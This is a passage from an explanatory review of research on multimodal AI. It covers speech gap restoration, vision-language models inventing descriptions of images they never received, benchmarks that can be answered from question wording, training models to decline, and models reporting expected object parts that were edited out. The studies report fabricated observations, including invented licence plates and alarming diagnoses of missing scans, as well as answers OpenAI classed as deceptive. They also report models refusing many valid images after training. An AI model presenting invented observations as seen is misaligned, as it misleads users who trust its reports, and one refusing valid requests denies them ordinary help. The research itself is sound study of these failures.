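The system runs the generator with several combinations of text and sound and then chooses among the results. To do so, it estimates how much the recording and the video each support a transcript:

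evidence from sound = log P(transcript given the recording) − log P(transcript given silence)

evidence from lips = log P(transcript given the video) − log P(transcript given a motionless mouth)

Word confidence lacks this subtraction. A phrase that is just as probable given silence doesn't score higher for being likely in general, so the result comes close to a log likelihood ratio. The score made only a modest difference. It changed the choice for about one input in ten, and on noisy speech it lowered the average word error rate by 0.7 percentage points compared with weighting all the candidates equally.

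To test the system, the researchers cut between one and ten consecutive words from 4.8-second English video clips. They scored 2,092 gaps whose words Whisper had transcribed correctly from the undamaged sound. The system restored every missing word in 39.3% of them, compared with 30.7% for the lip reader alone. A better lip reader raised the system's score to 43.8%. Without the final selection step, the system restored 72.5% of single words but only 23.7% of gaps of seven to ten words.

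Whisper also transcribed the restored speech for scoring, which is a concern because it might fill in words itself. A second recogniser gave nearly the same result, 38.3%. In a separate test on noisy speech, the preferences of 16 listeners broadly agreed with Whisper's scores.

The researchers also tested how much the lip movements helped by changing what the language model received. It filled 36.2% of the gaps correctly with the lip reader's suggestions, 3.2% with only the audible words around the gap, and 2.3% with suggestions from somebody else's video. Most of the correct answers therefore depended on the speaker's mouth movements.

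The result was different for 116 gaps in clips where the speaker's mouth was hard or impossible to read because it was turned away, covered by a hand or animated. For these gaps, the language model did about as well from context alone (23.3%) as with the lip reader's suggestions (22.4%). The full system restored 25.9% of them, three times as many as the lip reader, but it was mostly guessing from context and was wrong about three times out of four.

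A system that fills gaps in speech can also treat a pause as missing speech. In the main test, the gaps were completely silent and easy to find. When the researchers filled the gaps with background noise, they needed a detector that looked for moving lips without audible speech. This detector also reported gaps in 2.7% of undamaged clips from one collection and 9.2% from another. In those clips, the system would prompt the language model to fill in words when none were missing.

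If the noise is too loud to use any of the original sound, the generator even has to base the voice on the speaker's appearance. Razlighi and colleagues say that users should mark the output as restored and should not treat it as evidence of what a person said. Listeners would need that label because words guessed from context sound just as fluent as words read from the lips.

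## AI models that describe images they were never given

A vision-language model takes images and text as input and answers in text. People use these models to read charts, identify plants and interpret medical scans. *Mirage* (Asadi, O'Sullivan and colleagues, 2026) studied what they write when a question refers to an image that nobody attached. When the researchers asked for the number on a licence plate, Google's Gemini-3-Pro answered "BYR 3342" and added that the plate was from Texas. When they asked for the size of a crowd, it wrote that the image showed ninety-eight people.

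The Stanford University researchers call such an answer a mirage, meaning that the model describes an image it never received and doesn't indicate that the image is missing. In an ordinary hallucination, a model adds false details to an input it has. Whisper's transcripts of silence are close to mirages, except that Whisper received a recording.

### Two hundred questions without images

The test consists of 200 questions, ten in each of 20 categories such as X-rays, handwriting and satellite pictures. Each model received the questions as plain text, without further instructions. The models included GPT-5, Gemini-3-Pro, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Opus 4.5, and all of them produced mirages for more than 60% of the questions on average. Many evaluations of AI models include an instruction such as "Base your statements on the visual evidence in the data." Adding such an instruction raised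 the rate to 90–100% for most models.

Different models gave different answers to the same question about a missing image, each with convincing detail. When asked what tissue a microscope slide showed, GPT-5 described kidney and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described heart muscle. When asked about a picture of a celestial object, GPT-4.1 described Saturn with its rings, Gemini-3-Pro described Mars with a polar ice cap, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 described the cratered Moon, though nothing in the question favoured any of these answers.

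A missing image is more like the silent gap in Warren's experiment than the cough, because nothing could have hidden a picture. The only sign of an image was the question, which assumed there was one. A person in the same position would normally ask for the picture.

The researchers had GPT-5 judge whether each response mentioned the missing image or expressed uncertainty, and they counted every other response as a mirage. This rule counts a one-word answer as a mirage even though it describes nothing, but excludes an invented description that expresses some doubt.

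Asadi and colleagues also asked Gemini-3-Pro to describe and diagnose five kinds of medical image that did not exist, 200 times each. "Normal" and no diagnosis were among the most common single results, but the diseases together outnumbered them. They included melanoma and a type of heart attack that needs immediate treatment. The prompt stated that one image was attached and asked for a "final diagnosis", so it pushed the model towards an answer more strongly than the 200 questions did. It may even be reasonable to expect disease in pictures that people send in for diagnosis. But a person whose photograph of a mole failed to upload could still receive an alarming report about it.

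### Answering well from the wording of a question

Developers usually measure a model's visual ability with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of questions about images. Asadi and colleagues ran four models on six benchmarks with and without the images and calculated:

mirage score = accuracy without images / accuracy with images

On average, the models kept 70–80% of their accuracy without the images. Averages for individual benchmarks ranged from 60% to 99%, and medical benchmarks were near the top.

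Lucky guesses inflate these scores. The medical benchmark VQA-RAD, in the version tested, consists of yes-or-no questions. Random guessing would get half of them right, so a model that scores 70% with images would have a mirage score of 71% if it only guessed without them. MedXpertQA-MM, another medical benchmark, has five options per question. GPT-5.1 answered 43.9% of its questions correctly without images and 65.5% with them, a mirage score of 67%. If we subtract the 20% that random guessing would achieve from both figures, the score falls to 52%.

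The paper also states that every model got more of its accuracy from the text than from the images. Its results for Gemini-3-Pro on MedXpertQA-MM contradict this, because the model scored 37.9% without images and 77.8% with them, a gain of 39.9 points.

Even so, the wording of these questions clearly reveals a lot about the answers. To find out how much, the researchers trained a small text-only language model on 100,000 questions and answers from ReXVQA, a large chest X-ray benchmark. On test questions it had not seen, the model beat all the leading vision-language models and outscored radiologists by more than 10% on average. It also wrote explanations that referred to findings on the X-rays, and some of these explanations were indistinguishable from the reference ones.

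The model had learned from 100,000 examples which answers tend to go with which wording in this test, and the radiologists had no such practice. The result does not make the model a good radiologist, and it is a strong reason to distrust the benchmark as a measure of how well anyone reads X-rays.

Inferring an answer from a question's text and inventing an observation are better treated separately, though the study treats them as one phenomenon. Suppose a question describes a heavy smoker who is coughing blood and asks which of five diagnoses the X-ray supports. The history favours lung cancer, so a model that gives that answer without the X-ray has made a sound inference. But if it writes that the image shows a mass in the right lung, it has invented an observation, even if the real X-ray shows one. The listener in the kitchen made the same mistake by saying "I heard peel" when only the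 conversation had suggested the word.

The mirage score only counts correct answers, so it measures inference but not how often a model presented its answer as something it had seen. Most of the benchmark prompts also said that the model "MUST select exactly one answer", so a model that picked a letter was following instructions. The 200 questions are a better test of false claims to have seen something, because a model can't infer the number from a question like "What is the license plate number shown?"

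Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026), in *Mirage Probes*, hypothesise that a similar division exists inside the models. Some mirages would come straight from the text, while in others the model would build an internal representation of an image that isn't there. They trained simple classifiers on the internal activity of two open models to recognise answers that stayed the same whether or not the model had the image. An answer can also stay the same because the image confirmed what the text suggested, so these labels are only a rough guide to whether a model ignored the image. The classifiers generally worked best on radiology questions with little text to go on.

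### Mirage against open guessing

Asadi and colleagues then compared mirages with honest guesses. They gave GPT-5.1 questions from three benchmarks with the images removed, and in one condition they told the model that the image was missing and that it should take its best guess. Accuracy was lower in that condition on all three benchmarks. On MMMU-Pro, which covers 30 academic subjects, the model did worse in 23 subjects when told to guess, better in five and equally well in two.

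An ideal reasoner would do equally well whether or not it was told that the image was missing, because the question contains the same information either way. The researchers propose that the model reasons cautiously from the question when told to guess, but otherwise also exploits hidden patterns in how the benchmark's questions and answers are written. In support of this, they found that naming the benchmark in the prompt raised Gemini-3-Pro's accuracy without images.

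A simpler explanation is possible, because the added instruction asked the model to give a reason for its choice, which may also have affected its accuracy. The comparison covers only one model, and the researchers acknowledge they have not identified the mechanism. The result still matters for benchmark builders, many of whom find questions that don't need an image by asking a model to guess. If models guess worse when told to guess, this method will miss some of those questions.

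Asadi and colleagues propose a stricter filter that removes every question that any of the compared models answers correctly without its image. With three models, the filter left only 23–26% of the questions in three benchmarks. Luck accounts for part of the loss. If three models guessed at random and independently among five options, at least one would be right on 49% of the questions.

### Why one test found 9% and another more than 60%

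Seven months before the Stanford study, OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reported much lower rates of a similar problem. OpenAI's earlier models sometimes answered questions about images that were not available. While training gpt-5-thinking, the version of GPT-5 that reasons at length before answering, the company removed important content from some requests and rewarded the model for admitting that it could not do the task. It also rewarded this admission when coding tasks were impossible or search tools were broken.

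OpenAI then removed all the images from CharXiv, a benchmark about charts. It classified 87% of answers from its previous reasoning model, o3, as deceptive, compared with 9% of those from gpt-5-thinking. The two models differ in other ways, so the comparison cannot prove that this training caused the whole drop, but the training targeted exactly this problem and the drop is very large.

GPT-5 was also among the models with mirage rates above 60% in the Stanford test. Several differences between the tests could explain the gap:

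- **Scoring.** OpenAI counts an answer as deceptive if it misrepresents the model's reasoning or actions. Asadi and colleagues count every answer that neither mentions the missing image nor expresses doubt. A bare "Spanish" in reply to a question about a newspaper's language is a mirage under their rule, but may not be deceptive under OpenAI's.
- **Settings.** The 9% is for a model that reasons before it answers. The Stanford test included some versions with reasoning switched off or set low.
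- **Prompts.** Asadi and colleagues added "Answer based on the image" to questions that would also make sense without one. They found fewer mirages in ordinary chat products than through the interface for programmers, but the difference disappeared when the prompt stated that there was an attachment.
- **Subject.** OpenAI's test covers charts, while the Stanford questions span 20 categories.

OpenAI also tested its model on the kind of gap it had trained for. On AbstentionBench, which contains many other kinds of unanswerable questions, the share that the model recognised as unanswerable rose only from 44% to 53%. This suggests that learning to admit that a chart is missing carries over only partly to other gaps. The tests differ in so many ways that we cannot tell how much each difference affects the results. A mirage rate means little without the exact wording of the prompt, because the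 prompt alone has such a large effect.

### How often newer models point out a missing image

Han, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Science Edge Evaluation*, provide figures for more recent models. They removed the images from 1,116 questions about laboratory results and counted how often each of 28 models pointed out that the image was missing and withheld an answer. The average was 9.2%, but the models varied widely:

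| Model | Withheld an answer because the image was missing | Correct with images | Correct without images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.7 | 51.2% | 37.0% | 12.8% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 48.5% | 53.2% | 19.2% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 48.0% | 53.7% | 19.9% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | 8.8% | 44.2% | 24.5% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 0.8% | 54.9% | 31.4% |

The other 99.2% of Gemini 4 Argon's responses were not necessarily fabricated. The model was prompted to answer, and a response that noted the missing image and then guessed did not count as withholding an answer. Empty responses and general refusals did not count either. Han and colleagues warn that a lack of acknowledgment does not establish hallucination.

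The last column also shows how ordinary scoring can lower a model's score for withholding answers when it lacks evidence. Without images, GPT-6 Astra has a much lower total accuracy than Gemini 4 Argon because its 536 withheld answers all counted as wrong. It was right on about 38% of the questions it answered, compared with 32% for Gemini 4 Argon. Some of this difference may be because GPT-6 Astra withheld answers to the harder questions, but a developer who looks only at total accuracy would prefer Gemini 4 Argon, which almost never withholds an answer.

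### Models that register a blank image and still answer

One possible explanation for mirages is that the model does not detect that anything is wrong. Hong and Quan (2026) tested this in *To See or To Please* with nine open models, whose internal workings researchers can examine. They asked each model 1,000 questions about photographs, then repeated the questions with a black picture in place of each photograph.

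Hong and Quan measured whether the black picture made sentences such as "The image is completely black" more probable as a response, and whether it changed the probabilities of the words in the model's answer. They also checked whether the model answered anyway. In 28.1% of the 9,000 cases, the black picture had both effects and the model still invented an answer. In 47.8%, the model refused or pointed out that the picture was blank. An earlier version of the paper reported the first figure as 75.9%, but its method counted many refusals as invented answers, and Hong and Quan have withdrawn that figure.

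The models differed greatly. Pixtral-12B registered the black picture and answered anyway in 71.8% of cases, while the two Qwen3-VL models refused in 93% and 98%. Larger models were not always better. In the older Qwen2.5-VL family, the small version registered the black picture and still answered in 25.5% of cases, and the large version in 40.1%. Users would rarely notice the problem from the text. Two people who independently read 25 such answers agreed that 20 gave no sign that anything was wrong with the image.

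Hong and Quan also found that a simple classifier could tell from a model's internal activity, with at least 99% accuracy, whether the picture was black. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because in eight of the nine models the classifier was already almost perfect at the first layer, where it may only be detecting that black pixels differ from a photograph. The change in the probability of "The image is completely black" is more informative because it affects what the model might write. In those 28.1% of cases, the evidence for a blank picture had some effect, but not enough to outweigh the tendency to answer the question.

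Hong and Quan tried to fix the problem by training one model to prefer its answers to real photographs over its answers to black pictures, but its rate of invented answers to black pictures rose from 45.8% to 99.7%. They suggest that the model memorised the preferred text. Their faulty method may also have contributed, because they used it to select the training examples. In the main test, about two thirds of the answers it flagged from this model were really refusals. If the training examples were similar, they taught the model not to refuse.

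### Why ordinary training allows mirages

*Teaching Vision-Language Models to Decline* (Ahmed, Miah and colleagues, 2026) traces mirages to the way developers train these models. In training, the model receives an image and a question and assigns a probability to the correct answer. Developers train the model to reduce its loss, which is the negative logarithm of that probability. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is 1 bit when the probability is 50% and 0 when it is 100%.

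Suppose every training question is "Is there a fracture in this X-ray?" and the correct answer is "yes" 90% of the time. A model that reads every X-ray perfectly has a loss of 0. A model that ignores the X-rays can do no better than to give "yes" a probability of 90% every time. Its average loss is:

0.9 × log₂(1/0.9) + 0.1 × log₂(1/0.1) = 0.47 bits

If only half of the answers were "yes", ignoring the X-rays would cost 1 bit per question. If 99% were "yes", it would cost just 0.08 bits. In general, for an answer A, a question Q and an image V:

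lowest loss without the image − lowest loss with the image = H(A given Q) − H(A given Q and V)

H is the uncertainty that remains about the answer, and the difference is the information the image adds once the question is known. When the question already makes the answer predictable, the difference is small, and training does little to favour a model that uses the image. A model that ignores the X-rays can also be perfectly calibrated, like the kitchen listener who always says "90%".

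Many models do use images, although this part of the argument explains how a model could ignore images and still answer accurately. All 28 models that Han and colleagues tested lost accuracy when the images were removed. Across the ten kinds of question that Ahmed and colleagues used, images added between 1.2 and 77.3 percentage points of accuracy. A model that ignored images would be much less accurate on the kinds of question at the top of that range.

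The rest of the account applies even to a model that uses images perfectly. Ordinary training data contain no questions with a missing or mismatched image, so the loss never penalises anything the model writes in that situation. Ahmed and colleagues suppose that the model then behaves as if it were averaging over the images that usually accompany such a question:

answer without an image = average of the answers for all plausible images, weighted by how likely each image is

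They then approximate this average with the answer for the single most likely image. Suppose that a question about a celestial object comes with a picture of the Moon in 50% of cases, Mars in 30% and Saturn in 20%. The average gives the Moon a probability of 50%, which is a reasonable guess if the model presents it as a guess. Under the approximation, the model answers as if the picture showed the Moon and confidently describes craters, even though the Moon is still only 50% likely.

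The supposition also explains the skew towards disease. People tend to collect medical images that show something noteworthy, so the likeliest image for a medical question is one that shows disease. But a model that always used the likeliest image would give the same diagnosis every time, and Gemini-3-Pro's diagnoses varied over 200 attempts. The model may instead pick one plausible image each time. Either way, the answer no longer reflects the uncertainty between the possible images.

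### Teaching models to decline

If mirages arise because training never includes examples with missing images, adding such examples should help. Ahmed and colleagues first trained models to match each question with its correct image. They then showed the models each of 3,000 questions four times: with its own image, a black picture, a wrong image of the same kind (such as another chest X-ray), and a wrong image of a different kind. In the last three cases, the correct response was to decline to answer.

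The evaluation covered ten models, three of which were trained more than once with different random seeds, giving 15 trained versions. The test used 1,000 new questions with black or wrong images. The original models produced mirages in 45.0–88.2% of these cases, and the trained versions did so in 2.9–18.1%. Both sets of rates are probably too high, because people who checked a sample of answers agreed with only about 60% of the mirages that the automatic judge had flagged.

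Further experiments on one model, Qwen2.5-VL-7B, showed which training examples made the difference:

| Training examples | Mirages, all black and wrong images | Mirages, black | Mirages, wrong image of the same kind | Valid images refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 44.7% | 72.4% | 37.2% | 1.6% |
| Correct images only | 96.4% | 100% | 93.6% | 0% |
| Correct and black images | 61.1% | 0% | 91.6% | 0% |
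| Correct images, some with unanswerable questions | 77.3% | 91.2% | 72.0% | 0.4% |
| All four kinds | 6.1% | 0% | 17.0% | 22.2% |

The second row is the best evidence for the training account. More training on ordinary examples, where every image belongs to its question, more than doubled the mirage rate. Training the model to decline to answer when the picture was black did not teach it to decline when the picture was wrong, and training it to decline unanswerable questions about a correct picture helped with neither. This fits OpenAI's finding that its model improved much more on missing charts than on other unanswerable questions.

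The main drawback is that trained models also refuse to answer about valid images. Four seeds of Qwen2.5-VL-7B refused 3.5–25.0% of valid images, and the seeds with the fewest mirages refused the most. A version of InternVL3-8B had the lowest mirage rate, 2.9%, but it refused 44.3% of valid images, and its accuracy on valid images fell from 52.9% to 35.9%.

The measures from Samuel's experiments with speech sounds can show whether training made a model better at recognising unsuitable images or only more inclined to refuse. The hit rate is how often the model avoids a mirage when the image is black or wrong, and the false alarm rate is how often it refuses a valid image. For Qwen2.5-VL-7B, averaged over the four seeds, refusals of valid images rose from 2.6% to 14.8%. This gives the following rough values of d′:

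| Image | Mirages before | Mirages after | d′ before | d′ after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 73.9% | 0.4% | 1.3 | 3.7 |
| Wrong, different kind | 23.7% | 3.5% | 2.7 | 2.9 |
| Wrong, same kind | 37.5% | 24.4% | 2.3 | 1.7 |

The model became much better at recognising black pictures. It also refused wrong images more often, but there is little sign that it got better at telling them from the right ones. Ahmed and colleagues report something similar for versions of the model trained with different seeds. When they adjusted two of these versions to refuse the same number of valid images, the two had nearly the same mirage rate.

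Whether the trade is worthwhile depends on how often images go missing. Suppose one upload in a hundred fails and leaves a black picture. In 1,000 requests, the original Qwen model would invent about seven answers to black pictures and refuse about 26 valid images. The trained model would invent almost none but refuse about 147 valid images. A simple program that checks for a missing or black image before the question reaches the model could catch these failures without the extra refusals.

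Wrong images are harder to detect. *Detect Before You Leap* (Miah, Haque and colleagues, 2026) uses a separate network to compare the question with the image before a model answers. In its test of 14 models, three quarters of the images were black or wrong, so a model that answered every question would have a mirage rate of 75%. The models' rates were 57.3–75.0%, so they answered at least 76% of the questions they should have declined. The separate check reduced the rate to 7.5%, or one in ten of those questions.

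Ahmed and colleagues compared their trained Qwen model with checks of this kind. The best checks prevented about as many mirages as the trained model, but the trained model gave more correct answers about valid images (45.4%, compared with 38.4% and 40.2% for two of the checks). The original model answered 55.2% correctly. Chest X-rays were among the hardest images for the trained models, because a scan of the wrong patient looks much like a scan of the right one. People also found such cases hard to judge, with the two annotators disagreeing about 46 of 140 answers to wrong images of the same kind, but only 13 of 140 answers to black pictures.

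## AI models that report what is usual instead of what is shown

A vision-language model can also misdescribe an image it did receive. Given a photograph of a bicycle without handlebars, it may report handlebars because bicycles normally have them. Researchers call it prior override when a model answers from expectation although the input shows something else. Unlike a model that describes an image nobody attached, this model has evidence against its answer.

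*Vision Language Models are Biased* (2025) reports an extreme case in which five models counted the legs in pictures of three-legged birds and five-legged mammals, and gave the right number only about 2% of the time. Newer models do much better on some tests of this kind, but not all.

### Photographs with an essential part removed

Luo, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *MissingBench-Verified*, edited real photographs to remove one essential part of an object, such as a kettle's spout or a bicycle's handlebar. They made 452 pairs of original and edited photographs, covering 387 different parts. In October 2026 they showed nine current models one photograph at a time and asked whether the part was visible. Each model gave a brief reason and then chose "clearly visible", "visible but hard to see" or "not visible".

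| Model | Originals: correct | Edited: "not visible" (correct) | Edited: "hard to see" | Edited: "clearly visible" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 97.1% | 70.1% | 9.3% | 20.6% |
| Qwen3.8 Omni Flash | 96.5% | 60.4% | 13.1% | 26.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 98.5% | 54.2% | 22.3% | 23.5% |
| Grok 4.7 | 94.2% | 50.0% | 16.8% | 33.2% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 99.8% | 46.9% | 17.5% | 35.6% |
| GLM 5.3 FlashX | 97.8% | 46.2% | 19.5% | 34.3% |
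| Kimi K2.5 | 96.5% | 45.1% | 4.6% | 50.2% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 99.1% | 42.7% | 18.1% | 39.2% |
| MiMo v2.6 Pro | 96.2% | 39.6% | 3.3% | 57.1% |

The scores on the originals show that the models could identify the named parts at that size and angle. They were right on the edited photographs 50.6% of the time on average. All nine models failed on 73 of them, and all nine succeeded on 72.

"Hard to see" might sometimes be a reasonable answer, because an edit can leave a smear that a viewer could mistake for an out-of-focus part. Three annotators rated all the photographs for signs of editing on a scale from 1 to 5. The edited ones averaged 2.8 and the originals 1.4, so many edits did leave traces. Yet the annotators chose "hard to see" for only 2.4% of the edited photographs and "not visible" for the other 97.6%.

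The comparison with people is not entirely fair to the models. The annotators' instructions mentioned that the set included edited images, which gave them a reason to read a smear as the trace of a removed part. The models received no warning about edits. Luo and colleagues also re-edited any photograph on which at least two annotators still reported the removed part, which partly guaranteed a high human score.

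Accepting "hard to see" as correct would raise the models' average to 64%. In the remaining 36% of cases, they said a part was clearly visible when it was not there, and a smear in the photograph would not justify that answer. If the editor has replaced the handlebars with background, the photograph is like Warren's recording with a silent gap, because nothing in it could be hiding them.

The question names the part, which could also have misled the models. Luo and colleagues therefore asked five of them to list every part they could see. The models listed the removed part for 20–49% of the edited photographs, depending on the model, and ranked in the same order as before.

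Samuel's measures of sensitivity and bias help show what kind of error this is. A hit means reporting a removed part as missing, and a false alarm means reporting a present part as missing. GPT-6.1 Sol had a hit rate of 46.9% and a false alarm rate of 0.2%, which gives a high d′ of about 2.8 and a bias of 1.5 towards saying that the part is there. Gemini 3.8 Flash found far more of the missing parts but raised more false alarms (2.9%), and its d′ is about 2.4. GPT-6.1 Sol raised only one false alarm in 452 photographs, so it is uncertain which model has the higher d′. But the figures suggest that much of the problem is a bias against calling an essential part missing, which a strong prior would produce.

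A different prompt reduced this reluctance in a smaller model, Qwen3-VL-8B. When Luo and colleagues told it that it was a careful visual inspector and should think step by step, it reported 45.6% of the missing parts instead of 29.4%, but its false-alarm rate rose from 2.9% to 7.5%. Its d′ stayed between 1.3 and 1.4, so the prompt made the model more likely to report missing parts without making it better at recognising them.

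Luo and colleagues also told the nine models that an object detector had failed to find the part. They had invented this report, but the part really was missing. When the models received the report after their first answer, their average accuracy rose to 66.1%, although 44–85% of errors remained, depending on the model. The models may have had good reason not to rely on such a report. OWLv2, the best of three real detectors they tested, found no part in 25.9% of the edited photographs, but also in 14.2% of the originals. A "not detected" from OWLv2 is therefore only 1.8 times as likely when the part is missing as when it is present, which makes it much weaker evidence than the photograph the models had already misjudged.

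These results don't show whether a model fails to detect that a part is missing or detects it and still reports what is usual. Luo and colleagues trained a simple classifier on the internal activity of Qwen3-VL-8B, and it separated edited from original photographs better than the model's answers did. But a similar classifier worked just as well on a region far from the missing part as on the region where the part had been, so the classifiers may have detected the editing rather than the missing part.

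Zhou, Zhang and Wang (2026), in *Diagnosing Visual Ignorance in Vision-Language Models*, offer stronger evidence that models can encode what they do not report. They used pairs of pictures, such as an ostrich with two legs and the same ostrich with three, and trained classifiers to read a count from each layer of a model. When two Qwen2.5-VL models wrongly gave the usual count, a middle layer had favoured the true count in 49.8% of the smaller model's errors and 62.5% of the larger model's. Later layers then favoured the usual count. The classifiers may also have relied on traces of editing, because a classifier that recognises an ostrich and an edit could infer an extra leg.

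### A formula for conflicts between text and images

Barua and colleagues studied conflicts between a passage and a picture, in which both answers have outside support. For example, a picture might show a blue sky while the passage describes it as overcast. For each of their 2,765 questions, the researchers blurred the picture in steps and, separately, replaced more and more of the passage's words with random ones. The models' preferences shifted gradually towards whichever source was still readable.

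The formula that predicts these preferences is:

s = βT·eT + βV·eV + π0

- **s** is the model's preference when it has both sources: the natural logarithm of the odds of the passage's answer against the picture's answer. A positive value favours the passage.
- **π0** is the prior, the same preference when the model has only the question.
- **eT** is the evidence from the passage, measured as the change in preference when the model receives the passage alone.
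- **eV** is the evidence from the picture, measured in the same way. It is usually negative, because the picture supports the other answer.
- **βT** and **βV** are the weights the model gives to the two kinds of evidence. Under Bayes' rule both would be 1, provided that the passage and the picture are independent sources.

For a model called Qwen3.5-4B and a set of questions about real-world scenes, the average evidence was 4.77 from the passage and −1.65 from the picture, and the average prior was −0.10. The fitted weights were 0.477 for text and 0.707 for images. With these values, the formula gives:

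s = 0.477 × 4.77 − 0.707 × 1.65 − 0.10 = 1.00

This corresponds to odds of 2.7 to 1 for the passage's answer, or 73%. The model therefore follows the text although it gives each unit of visual evidence about one and a half times as much weight. The passage simply supplies almost three times as much evidence. If either source became useless, its term would drop to zero:

| Input | From the passage | From the picture | Prior | s | Probability of the passage's answer |
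|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both sources clear | +2.27 | −1.17 | −0.10 | +1.00 | 73% |
| Picture useless | +2.27 | 0 | −0.10 | +2.17 | 90% |
| Passage useless | 0 | −1.17 | −0.10 | −1.27 | 22% |

If both weights were 1, the probability in the first row would be 95%. By that standard, this model gives the passage too little weight.

Some earlier researchers described models as having "blind faith in text". Barua and colleagues attribute much of this reliance on text to the evidence itself, because a passage states its answer directly while a picture needs interpretation. With undamaged inputs, the passages supplied 1.4 to 3.8 times as much evidence as the pictures. Even Gemma3-4B, which followed the text more than Qwen3.5-4B did, weighted the two sources almost equally or favoured text only modestly.

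To test the formula, the researchers fitted the weights on inputs with at most one damaged source, then predicted preferences for new questions with both sources damaged. R², the share of the variation that the formula accounts for, was 0.80–0.86 for three models and 0.69 for Gemma3-4B. A rule that follows whichever source is more convincing on its own had an R² 0.22–0.35 lower. The same weights predicted preferences about as well for other kinds of damage, when black pixels covered parts of the picture and the passage became vaguer.

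The formula can fit well even when a model reads its sources badly, because it takes the evidence from the model's own reactions. A picture that the model misreads counts as weak evidence, however clear it is to a person. The measured preference can also differ from the answer a user would get. When the models reasoned before choosing between the two answers, their choice matched the preference in 75–82% of the cases that passed a consistency check.

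Only counting answers would miss some of the effect of image damage. In *Which Source Wins?* (2026), several models already favoured the text when the image was clear, but their underlying preference kept shifting as the image became harder to read.

### How people combine sight and touch

Barua and colleagues adapted their formula from research on human perception. In a well-known experiment from 2002, Marc Ernst and Martin Banks asked four people to judge the height of a ridge that they could see, feel or both. When both senses were available, the two heights sometimes differed slightly. The best estimate is then a weighted average, in which each sense counts in proportion to its reliability:

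weight of sight = (1/variance of sight) / (1/variance of sight + 1/variance of touch)

People could detect height differences of about 8.5% by touch alone. By sight alone, they could detect differences of 4% in a clear display and 20% in a very noisy one. From these figures, the rule predicts a weight for sight of about 82% in the clear display and 15% in the noisy one. People's judgments shifted from sight towards touch much as predicted, even though the amount of noise changed unpredictably from trial to trial.

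These weights differ from βT and βV. In the ridge experiment, the weight given to sight falls as the display gets noisier. In Barua and colleagues' formula, blur already reduces the evidence eV, and βV measures only whether the model gives too much or too little weight to what remains. An ideal observer would keep βV at 1 at every level of blur.

People combine perceptual cues optimally in some studies but not in others. Allen and Goldreich (2026), in *Humans optimally integrate cutaneous and proprioceptive cues in haptic size perception*, report that people optimally combine the feel of a disc's edge with the distance between their fingers when judging its size. But Kirsch and Kunde (2019), in *Multisensory integration in virtual interactions with distant objects*, found that people's cue weights changed in the right direction but differed systematically from the predicted values. Language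 models also vary in how closely they match the ideal. In *Emergent Bayesian Behaviour and Optimal Cue Combination in LLMs*, Llama-4 Maverick did better than a weighted average based on reliability, apparently by combining cues in a more complex way.

The conflicts in the ridge experiment were also much milder than those in the tests of AI models. The two heights differed by at most 11%, and none of the four people noticed. According to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026), the brain also takes into account how likely two signals are to come from the same source. Someone who sees a blue sky and reads that it was grey might decide the passage describes another day. Barua and colleagues' formula has no term for this possibility.

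### What decides between a picture and the prior

The formula also cannot show whether a model relies too much on its prior when it is given a picture but no passage. The formula defines the picture's evidence as the model's preference with the picture minus its preference without it. Adding the prior back therefore always gives its preference with the picture, even if most of what the picture shows did not affect that preference. Measuring prior override requires a measure of the picture's clarity that does not depend on the model's response.

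Vankadaru and DuTell (2026), in *Believing Is Seeing*, used the amount of blur or noise that they had added. Most of their results come from WHOOPS, a collection of strange pictures, such as one of a pirate with an eagle on his shoulder. They counted a picture only if the model gave the expected answer, here "parrot", when it had no image. With clean pictures, eleven open models gave the image's answer in 64–82% of these cases. The researchers then fitted this rule:

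log odds of the image's answer = a × log(clarity) − b × (strength of the prior) + c

For blur, clarity is 1/(1 + σ²), where σ is the amount of blur, so a sharp picture has a clarity of 1. The strength of the prior is how strongly the model favours the expected answer without the picture. The constants a and b are the weights on these two factors, and c sets the starting level.

For LLaVA-1.5-7B, the weight on clarity (a) was 0.31 and the weight on the prior (b) was 0.22. With clean pictures, the model gave the answer shown in the image 73% of the time, or at odds of about 2.8 to 1. A blur of 8 lowers clarity to 1/65, which multiplies those odds by 0.27 and reduces the probability to about 43%. Strengthening the prior by one unit of log-odds multiplies the odds by 0.80. The two effects add in log-odds, so the same blur reduces the odds by the same factor whether the prior is weak or strong.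 Blur and prior strength each had a clear effect on ten of the eleven models.

However, they are poor predictors of which answer wins for an individual picture, together explaining only 3–10% of the variation in pictures that the researchers had not used to fit the rule. Barua and colleagues got a much better fit, partly because they measured how much each picture affected the model, while Vankadaru and DuTell gave every picture with the same blur the same clarity value. An eagle that fills half the picture and a distant one in the corner would get the same value, although the same blur could hide the small one completely.

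Changes to the unexpected object affect the models' answers more than changes to the rest of the picture. Blurring only the object lowered the models' preference for the answer shown in the image, while turning an equal area elsewhere grey had almost no effect. When the whole picture was blurry, restoring the object alone raised the rate at which models favoured the image's answer by 10–35 percentage points in all nine models tested. But sharpening the object in an already clear picture did not help, and cropping the picture to the object usually made results worse.

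Vankadaru and DuTell also identified 20 attention heads in each model that carry the answer shown in the image. Attention heads are components that move information between positions in the input. Tripling the effect of these heads corrected 12–33% of the cases in which the model had answered from its prior instead of the image. On a second collection of pictures, amplifying them worked better than amplifying random heads in only five of nine models, and it also reversed some answers that had followed the image. The models used the same pathway for pictures that matched their priors, so there may be no separate override mechanism that developers could switch off.

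Tests of blur can mislead if researchers blur the pictures before they are shrunk. Three of the models shrink every picture to 224 or 336 pixels across, which removes most of the blur from a large photograph. When Vankadaru and DuTell blurred the full-size pictures, clarity seemed to make almost no difference to these models. When they blurred the pictures after shrinking them, *a* increased from nearly zero to at least 0.31.

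They also tested three commercial models on WHOOPS. GPT-6.1 Sol gave the answer shown in the image in 90% of cases when the pictures were unblurred and 76% at the strongest blur. Claude Sonnet 5.5 fell from 92% to 84%, and Gemini 4 Argon from 95% to 91%. GPT-6.1 Sol had recognised only 47% of the missing parts in Luo and colleagues' photographs, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 only 54%.

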